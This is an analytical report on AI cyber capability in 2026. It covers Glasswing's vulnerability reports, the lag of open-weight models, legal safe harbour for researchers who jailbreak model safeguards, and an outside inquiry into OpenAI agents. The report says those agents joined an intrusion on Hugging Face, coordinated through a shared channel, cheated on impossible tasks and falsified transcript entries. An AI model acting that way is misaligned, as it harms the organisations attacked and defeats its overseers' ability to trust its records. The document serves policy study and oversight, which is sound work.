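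Garrity also cites the ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws that somebody else had already reported can instead appear among the 419 withdrawn entries, along with retractions and clerical changes. Other people do sometimes find a flaw first. In an earlier article, VulnCheck describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security vendor AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

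VulnCheck had tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic by November, and knew of attacks exploiting only two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It is weak evidence, because attackers never use most published flaws. Glasswing was also meant to help defenders repair flaws before anyone attacked them, so a low number of attacks could mean that it worked. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may have affected the article's tone more than its numbers.

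### The load on maintainers

The evidence better supports Garrity's claims about the people who receive the reports. As early as May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws by then, so that average presumably counts only the quicker repairs.

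Even a wrong report can create a lot of work, as Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl shows. In May he and his colleagues spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed, and ended up with one, of low severity. By November he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Six were real but of low severity, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

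These results may not conflict with Anthropic's 94.2% rate of confirmed findings as much as they seem to. That rate covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and the firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. Curl is also only one project, and it has been unusually well examined.

Maintainers increasingly get reports that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces a free scanner that sends results to projects that sign up, without human review. By October, Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. In November it lowered its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had probably reviewed the same bug twice.

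Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The advice is fair, but it leaves out the projects that need the most help. Most of Anthropic's support comes as credits for its models, including a $35 million fund for open-source security that it announced in August. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but somebody who knows the project still has to review and release it.

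### How far behind open-weight models are

A head start ends when attackers can get an equally capable model without safeguards, most likely an open-weight one. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber ability. On 70 short tasks, such as analysing a compiled program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

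AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because the tests used only a few networks. Those networks also had no active defenders. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

If open-weight models catch up within seven months of Glasswing's launch, attackers would have an equal of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of projection because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, and the older lag doesn't show how quickly open models will match them. In July, the British and American testers still placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the leaders. CAISI's comparison of American and Chinese models since early 2025, reported by The Decoder, also shows the Chinese models consistently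 behind, though both groups are improving.

A lag of the same number of months also leaves a model further behind than it used to. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February estimate from AISI that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Length is measured by how long a task takes a human expert. If the estimate holds, a model 4 to 7 months behind the leader can handle tasks between about a third and a little over half as long. Under AISI's earlier estimate of an eight-month doubling time, the same lag would have left it handling tasks at least half as long.

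Open-weight models, however, can be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $85 with a closed Claude model and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts may help if the model only sometimes fails at a necessary step, but not if it can't do that step at all.

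The developer of an open-weight model can also try to lengthen the head start. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. The new model still fails twice as many of the tasks as it would have without the removal.

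Removing the material has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because it leaves no ability for a user to unlock. But much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably general programming skill, which Moonshot has every reason to keep. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the weights became public on November 4, almost seven months after Glasswing began. The test score alone doesn't establish whether K3.1 Pro is the equal of Mythos Preview, but it makes a head start of a year or more look unlikely.

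### What six months can achieve

Suppose a restricted model immediately finds 10,000 flaws, software maintainers fix 800 a month, and an equally capable model becomes public after six months. By then the maintainers have fixed 4,800, and the other 5,200 are exposed to anyone with the public model.

If discovery takes time as well, the slower of the two steps sets the pace. Until the flaws run out,

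flaws fixed = months of head start × the smaller of (flaws found per month, flaws that people can fix per month).

If partners find only 500 flaws a month, maintainers who could fix 800 a month will have fixed only 3,000 after six months. More partners would help until they find 800 a month between them. After that, extra partners help only if they also repair flaws. The table covers the first case, in which the model finds all 10,000 flaws at once.

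| Change to the example | Fixed after six months | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,800 | 5,200 |
| Twice as many partners searching, same people fixing | 4,800 | 5,200 |
| New partners who fix another 400 flaws a month | 7,200 | 2,800 |
| The same new partners, joining two months late | 6,400 | 3,600 |

Fixing another 400 flaws a month has the same effect as extending the head start by three months. A developer that can't control when its rivals catch up can still look for partners who will fix flaws.

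Glasswing seems to have had both kinds of problem. Companies can repair their own code quickly once they know what is wrong with it. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers have patched from Anthropic's reports in the months since. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Bringing in power companies and hospital suppliers in June therefore probably added repairs as well as discoveries, though two months late. Another company scanning the same volunteer-run libraries would mostly have added to the flaws waiting to be fixed.

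Those 2,100 patches came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already on general sale. Many organisations could evidently have made progress without Mythos. This weakens the claim that defenders needed exclusive access to get started, though they may still have needed it for the subtler flaws.

The example treats all flaws alike, but maintainers can do much better than the totals suggest if they fix the serious ones first. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are serious, fixing those will take five or six weeks. To identify them, maintainers need reliable severity ratings. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, which is too many to help maintainers decide where to start. The maintainers themselves gave 51.3% those ratings.

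An exposed flaw may never be attacked, since an attacker has to find it and have a use for it. But a patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, to give users time to update. A flaw that maintainers patch in the last month of the head start may still be open on many machines when an equally capable model arrives.

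### Picking winners among defenders

Anthropic's choice of partners also affects which security companies do well. After the March leak, shares in seven of them fell 5% to 11%, as investors worried that AI would reduce demand for their products. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners a few weeks later. Anthropic didn't name the other five at launch, although some may have been among the 40 or so further organisations.

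Partners can also use their access as advertising. On its *Glasswing* page, the security firm Tanium tells potential customers that it is testing Mythos on its own code through the project, and invites them to book a demonstration of its product. A competitor with equally good engineers but no invitation can't make that claim. Anthropic has commercial interests too, since the partners are current or potential customers and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell its models through their cloud platforms. This doesn't mean that Anthropic chose its partners badly, since any list of the companies whose software most people depend on would include those three.

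Anthropic's main argument for restricting access is that a wider release would have helped attackers sooner. This is convincing for Mythos Preview in April because, by its own account, Anthropic had no adequate safeguards and the model could write working exploits for people with no security training. Each extra partner also adds some risk. If every organisation has an independent 1% chance of losing control of an account during the head start, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. A stolen account is much less serious than published weights because Anthropic can close it, but the thief may have found several flaws by then.

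This argument justifies a small group, but it doesn't show who should be in it or who should decide. Anthropic could have kept the group at 50 and still published its criteria in advance, or asked people with no stake in the outcome to apply them. It described its criteria in June and worked with the US government on the expansion. The government's involvement provides some outside check but may not reassure companies in other countries.

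The case for restricting a model also weakens with time, because once attackers have an equal model, withholding the old one from other defenders protects nobody. By then, however, the developer usually has a better model and a new reason for restricting it. Glasswing partners moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 after two months. Each head start was temporary, but a company that Anthropic left out in April could have stayed behind its competitors indefinitely. Opening Mythos to applicants in October reduced this problem for firms that can pass the vetting.

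## Terms of service, the law and safe harbour for researchers who test AI systems

Project Glasswing partners use Claude Mythos to check other software for flaws, but some researchers look for flaws in the models themselves, for example by testing whether a public model's safeguards stop it from writing ransomware. Vetted access doesn't help much with this because it replaces the safeguards they want to test with looser ones. These researchers have to use the public version and try to make it do what its terms of service forbid.

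Suppose a doctoral student in Pittsburgh plans to send a hosted model several hundred requests for parts of a ransomware program, count how many it answers, and report the results to the company before she publishes. She won't run the code, and the company hasn't invited her to test the model.

### What the terms forbid

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not ask its models to do, and its terms of service make that list part of the contract. A researcher can show that a safeguard fails only by getting an answer the policy forbids, which breaches the contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other developers ruled out much of the research that had already exposed weaknesses in their models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by six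 of the same researchers, reported that company policies didn't let outsiders bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to American national security.

The three companies' terms have left slightly different openings for researchers. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 banned bypassing its guardrails to get harmful output unless the company had authorised it beforehand. Google's policy of December 2024 banned getting around its safety filters but let Google make exceptions for scientific and educational work. OpenAI's terms of use banned bypassing its safety measures, though the company has made a separate promise to some researchers. None of these lets researchers decide for themselves that their work qualifies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, confirm that in August 2026 probing a model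 for harmful outputs still violated developers' usage policies.

### Losing the account

A company can punish the student without going to court by closing her account. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its model reproduced copyrighted images, and gave no warning or reason. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses.

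The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the researchers' identities, so it shows that suspensions happen but not how often. It also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. However, its evidence came from colleagues who had gone ahead with such work, so it leaves out anyone who gave up for fear of a ban.

The student may need the same account for the rest of her doctorate, and if she shares an organisation's account, a suspension could cut off her colleagues too. Monitoring can also distort her results before any suspension. GPT-6 Astra refuses more requests from flagged users, so if her first fifty requests trigger a flag, the rest may be refused more often than a new customer's would be.

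Researchers can avoid the risk of suspension by testing open-weight models on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues say that much of the research at the time used Meta's Llama 2 for this reason. Fear of suspension therefore leads researchers to test the models whose safeguards matter least, since users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises to good-faith researchers. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

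The first promise is a legal safe harbour, under which the company would agree not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their testing as authorised under computer-crime law, make no copyright claim against them for bypassing technical protections, and waive any of its terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

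The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testing. It would review research proposals through an independent and timely process, offer a transparent appeal against suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would not limit research merely because the results might embarrass it.

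In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, promptly report what they found, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. If a test exposed another person's data, they would have to stop, report the exposure and delete their copies.

The paper also surveyed the policies of seven companies and found an appeals process for users who had broken the rules at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered ordinary security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A safe harbour on those terms gives little protection to a researcher whose findings might embarrass the company. The paper treats removing that discretion as the most important condition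 of a legal safe harbour.

Cohere and OpenAI went further at the time. According to the researchers' summary, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing and adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but left unclear exactly which activities that covered.

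### Could attackers hide behind it?

An attacker could also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, which a company or a court can check afterwards. Someone who uses the ransomware instead of reporting it has broken the conditions and isn't protected.

A legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue honest researchers, gives almost nothing to criminals who extort hospitals, because they don't worry much about being sued for breaking terms of service.

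This answer is weaker for the technical half, because a company that later exposes someone posing as a researcher can't take back the information that person got from its model. Suspensions protect the public partly by limiting how many times someone can try. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, a person suspended after 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding, compared with 95% for someone who makes 300 attempts. If a company never suspended users who mentioned research, it would lose much of that protection.

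The paper proposes two ways around this problem. Under the first, universities or nonprofit organisations would approve researchers, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. The student could probably get a key through her university, but someone working alone might not find a sponsor, and a company could still choose only friendly institutions as partners.

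The second way is an independent appeal after a suspension. This adds little risk, because the company can keep the account closed during the review. But the student would lose time, and if the model changes every few weeks, the version she was testing may be gone when she regains access.

### From safe harbour to flaw reports

In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals more with what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects. A shared system would help because a method that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat another's.

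Part of that system now exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, which already coordinates reports of software flaws. The tool is at an early stage, and companies can choose not to engage with it.

In September 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI gave cautious support to the idea that companies should invite such reports. Their post, *From bugs to bypasses*, discusses adapting the disclosure of software flaws to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised companies to fix the weaknesses they can find themselves before opening a programme, define clearly what counts as success, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.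 The agencies warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They didn't settle how to judge the severity of a bypass or how public a programme should be, and companies have since taken very different approaches to both.

### What companies accept now

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find ways past the safeguards that stop their models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and, once accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from revealing bypasses without its consent, even those it has already fixed. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings.

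Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a working method before the repair would help people who want such weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the agreements have no end date and may stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. They want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected developers straight away, and to describe their work in general terms after a repair. That would keep the dangerous details private while letting outsiders learn how often safeguards fail.

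Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber bypasses is much more open. Anthropic set it up for Fable 5 after the US government order that interrupted access to the model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and send the same report to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes more to outside pressure than to any difference in risk, and the timing supports their explanation. Anthropic may also regard a leaked method for getting help with a biological weapon as much harder to recover from than one for getting exploit code.

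Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude safeguard bypasses from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google has said that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers users to report them inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but could not explain the method or track the report. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a method that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

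Both writers have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper describes how companies treated his own reports, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release. But their account of the published rules is easy to check, and the unanswered email is a bad sign whatever SpaceXAI did with it internally. They suggest that companies may stay silent because recording a report and failing to act on it could create evidence for someone who later sues them. If so, a promise not to sue researchers doesn't by itself remove a company's reason to ignore them.

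The table compares what five companies offered researchers in 2024 with what they accepted in August 2026.

| Company | Early 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for security research, widened to some academic safety research | Paid programme for weapons-related bypasses, by application and under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Safe harbour for security research, with good faith at its sole discretion | A similar paid programme, plus an open, unpaid channel for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 |
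| Google | Bug bounty for ordinary security flaws | Bypasses excluded from its disclosure programme; feedback buttons inside products |
| Meta | Safe harbour for security research, with good faith at its sole discretion | Bypasses excluded |
| SpaceXAI | Not in the survey | Bypasses excluded from its bounty; an email address |

None of these programmes provides the full safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A company that accepts reports of bypasses hasn't necessarily given researchers permission to look for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing safe harbours may not clearly protect this kind of testing, because they apply to security programmes from which companies often exclude bypasses.

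In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It is a standard promise of authorisation and legal protection for people testing AI systems, which companies can adopt instead of writing their own. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for security research and on a change in American prosecution policy. HackerOne benefits when more companies invite outside testing, but a standard text also saves researchers from interpreting a different promise from every company. The safe harbour protects researchers only from legal action by organisations that adopt it.

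### The student's legal position

If the company makes no promise, the student has to consider contract law, computer-crime law and copyright law.

Her breach of contract is the easiest part for the company to prove. But to win damages, it would generally have to show that she caused it a loss, and a few hundred requests that she paid for cost it very little. This is another reason suspension is the more realistic threat.

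The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is less predictable. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, and it allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. The student has a valid account, which helps her. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a customer probably isn't hacking a model she is allowed to use when she asks it a forbidden question.

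The Court left open whether a contract can limit a user's access under the Act, or whether only technical barriers can. A company might also argue that its safeguard is a technical barrier and that the student broke through it. Longpre and colleagues call the legal analysis of attacks on AI models complex. They note that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to produce its evidence. If the company closes the student's account and she opens another under a friend's name, her position is much worse because she can no longer say she thought she had permission.

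Federal prosecutors are unlikely to pursue her. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that they should not charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, she must use the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, design the work to avoid harm, and use what she learns mainly to improve security or safety. Her plan to report the results and never run the code fits these conditions well. A prosecutor could still question whether a chatbot that writes ransomware on request has a "security flaw". It probably does when the safeguard exists to prevent attacks, but a researcher testing a model for racial bias would find it harder to argue that she was looking for a security flaw.

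The policy also has limits that aren't specific to AI. It guides federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue a researcher, and a state could still charge her under its own law. A later administration could also withdraw the policy.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which may include a model's software. Security researchers already had an exemption from this rule when, in 2023, a petitioner requested another for people studying bias in generative AI. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against the new exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

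That reasoning is partly reassuring for the student, because it suggests that her real obstacles are the account and the contract, which fits her experience so far. But denying an exemption isn't the same as ruling that she doesn't need one. A company could still sue and leave a court to decide whether a chatbot's refusal counts as a technical measure. Exemptions are reviewed every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

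A company could remove most of these risks by adopting the legal half of the safe harbour. Waiving its terms would address the contract risk, and promising to make no claim under section 1201 would address the copyright risk. Declaring the research authorised would prevent a hacking lawsuit and make a prosecution difficult, because the offence depends on a lack of authorisation. Longpre and colleagues caution that a company's promise protects researchers only from civil claims and can't bind the government. For the student's test, though, the company's permission would remove nearly all the legal risk. Companies that have withheld permission can't easily argue that the law leaves them no choice.

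### The British scheme for authorised testers

A company's permission to test its model does not protect researchers if the output is illegal. In Britain it is illegal to make or possess images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, and the law made no exception for developers checking what their own models could produce. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that such tests were either legally blocked or carried significant legal risk. Developers therefore couldn't identify when a safeguard failed or verify that a repair had worked. Most had to use methods that AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* calls indirect and imperfect.

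The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a legal defence for testers authorised by a minister. These testers may check whether a model can produce illegal images, much as the student checks for ransomware. They may also investigate whether somebody has built or adapted a tool for that purpose, which is closer to the hospital investigator's analysis of malware. The defence extends to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, but not to computer-crime offences, so it wouldn't help a British researcher accused of hacking.

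According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could become authorised testers. AISI expects only a small number of testers to be authorised. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, change those conditions, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Testers may have to pay fees to cover the cost of the scheme, and those who break the conditions may face criminal fines. AISI said it would work with the Home Office and outside experts on rules to stop illegal material from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

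The power to set up the scheme came into force on June 29, 2026, but no tester is protected until the government has written detailed regulations, both Houses of Parliament have approved them, and the minister has authorised that tester. A developer who ran the test before then would still be breaking the law. The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence had not yet come into force in the version of the Act published in August 2026.

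The British scheme decides in advance who may test, while a safe harbour protects anyone whose conduct meets its conditions. Advance authorisation suits tests for illegal images, because every successful test creates one and a few well-supervised organisations can do most of the testing. It would suit the student's research less well, because a fragment of ransomware on her computer harms nobody unless she or a thief uses it, and companies learn more about their safeguards when many people with different ideas try to defeat them. Unlike the student, though, authorised testers know before they start that the law permits their work.

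Testing before release is also limited, whatever legal defence testers have, because a developer can test the original model thoroughly and still learn little about what someone else's altered copy will do. AISI acknowledges that offenders will keep adapting models after release, particularly open-weight ones that they run on their own machines.

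## Outside investigators inside AI companies

A researcher without inside access sees only the answers a model gives. One whom the company invites inside may also read its records, question its staff and run versions of the model that customers never get. She can learn far more, but the company decides how much she sees and often how much she may publish.

### Levels of access

A tester with an ordinary account can find out what the public can get from a model. One harmful answer proves that a safeguard can fail, but the tester can't prove that it always holds, even after a thousand refusals.

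To measure the model's full ability, the tester needs it without safeguards. This can mean turning off the classifiers and monitoring around the model, or using a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to answer nearly everything. Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests after the Hugging Face intrusion and said it had run them without its usual classifiers and monitoring. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the models still had their safety training. Such a model can refuse a task it is able to do, so its score may understate its ability. A helpful-only model gives a better estimate, and OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber suggest that the difference can be large.

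Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An investigator who can read it has a better chance of telling an accident from a deliberate breach of the rules. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report includes 44 incidents in which an AI agent deliberately acted against its users' intentions. A model can leave things out of its written reasoning, so the reasoning doesn't prove motive, and investigators still have to compare it with what the model did.

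An investigator with access to a model's weights can retrain it or study its internal activations, and so find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Every copy of a closed model that leaves the company is another that could be stolen, so it's safer for the investigator to work on the company's machines.

Training data can help explain why a model misbehaved. The records of a break-in may show when a model began ignoring its instructions, but the cause may lie in training months earlier. An investigator can search the training records for similar behaviour. She can also ask the developer to retrain the model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears, but this is slow and expensive for a large model.

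To find out whether anyone at the company saw a warning and ignored it, an investigator needs to interview staff and read internal documents. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviewing several employees and checking their accounts against the documents makes a false story harder to keep up.

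One kind of access doesn't guarantee the others. At OpenAI in August 2026, investigators could read more than a thousand records of what a model had done, but they couldn't ask the model any questions.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

Hugging Face's forensics could establish what the intruder had done on its systems, but OpenAI had the records of how the models had reasoned. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine those records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They published their findings on August 26.

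Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI to investigate. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This is a fair question, because the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and a model with an impossible task has a reason to cheat. The answer could also shift some of the attention from OpenAI's training to the test.

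The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After each of their first two drafts raised doubts about the data, OpenAI invited them back for another two days, for a total of six. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

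Returning to OpenAI gave the investigators much more evidence. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one AI agent. OpenAI had assembled these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could leave out agents that had helped in other ways. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main communication channel. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

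The investigators then checked how complete the larger collection was. They took 100 messages at random from a separate record of the channel and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, so the check would not have detected consistent tampering with both. It is still much better than accepting an assurance that nothing is missing, and other investigators could use it too.

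### Evidence out of reach

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The lack of access especially weakens the answer to OpenAI's question about the test. With access, the investigators could have given the same model only solvable tasks and checked whether it still cheated. Instead, they had to infer the effect of the impossible tasks from what the agents had written at the time.

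The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided some on several occasions, but they could only ask for records they had reason to think existed. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign to the contrary. But many transcripts were missing small parts, and the agents had falsified entries in some, so the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed something.

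The volume of evidence was also a difficulty. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of Sol made up the other 5% or so of the agents under investigation. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. A model from another developer would have been a useful check. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its records to a competitor, but an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that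 problem, much as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face.

Several subjects were outside the agreed scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. A company that fears being the next Hugging Face would probably care most about the repairs. OpenAI later let outsiders test one related subject, its internal system for monitoring misbehaviour. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and had found new weaknesses.

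### Control over the findings

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. In return, they could tell readers whether the redactions had removed anything important. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text marks a gap. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The private version had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

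Wijk and colleagues think the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them access while its own investigation was still running, and its staff answered questions during an unusually busy period. Critics replied that the result was not truly independent, because OpenAI set the limits and the investigators' access to future incidents depends on its goodwill.

METR's work relies on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a bad experience for OpenAI would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this concern affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, and readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

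The record of the visits still counts in OpenAI's favour. After complaints about missing data, the company supplied four times as many transcripts, which it would hardly have done if it wanted a whitewash. But under a voluntary arrangement like this one, a company with more to hide could refuse to invite anyone, so such inquiries are likely to be most common at the companies that need them least.

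### METR's fuller proposal

METR published its own plan for such investigations on July 28, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. It wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR asked that investigators be able to run every model involved, recreate the incident in similar conditions, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also wanted experiments that remove parts of the training data.

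In August its staff got the transcripts and the interviews. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resemble ones in the plan, but the inquiry left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. It also left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which an investigator would need to run the model to answer, and how training had produced the behaviour, which an investigator would need the training data to answer.

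METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. The August inquiry supplied those facts well. But until someone carries out a full investigation, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's explanation of why its models behaved as they did and its judgement that the repairs address the cause.

### Embedded assessors

On June 26 METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. About two weeks later, copies of the same model joined the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluators may not have missed anything, because testing a finished model before release doesn't cover what its developer does with that model and others inside the company. Outsiders have to be inside the company while that work is going on to examine it.

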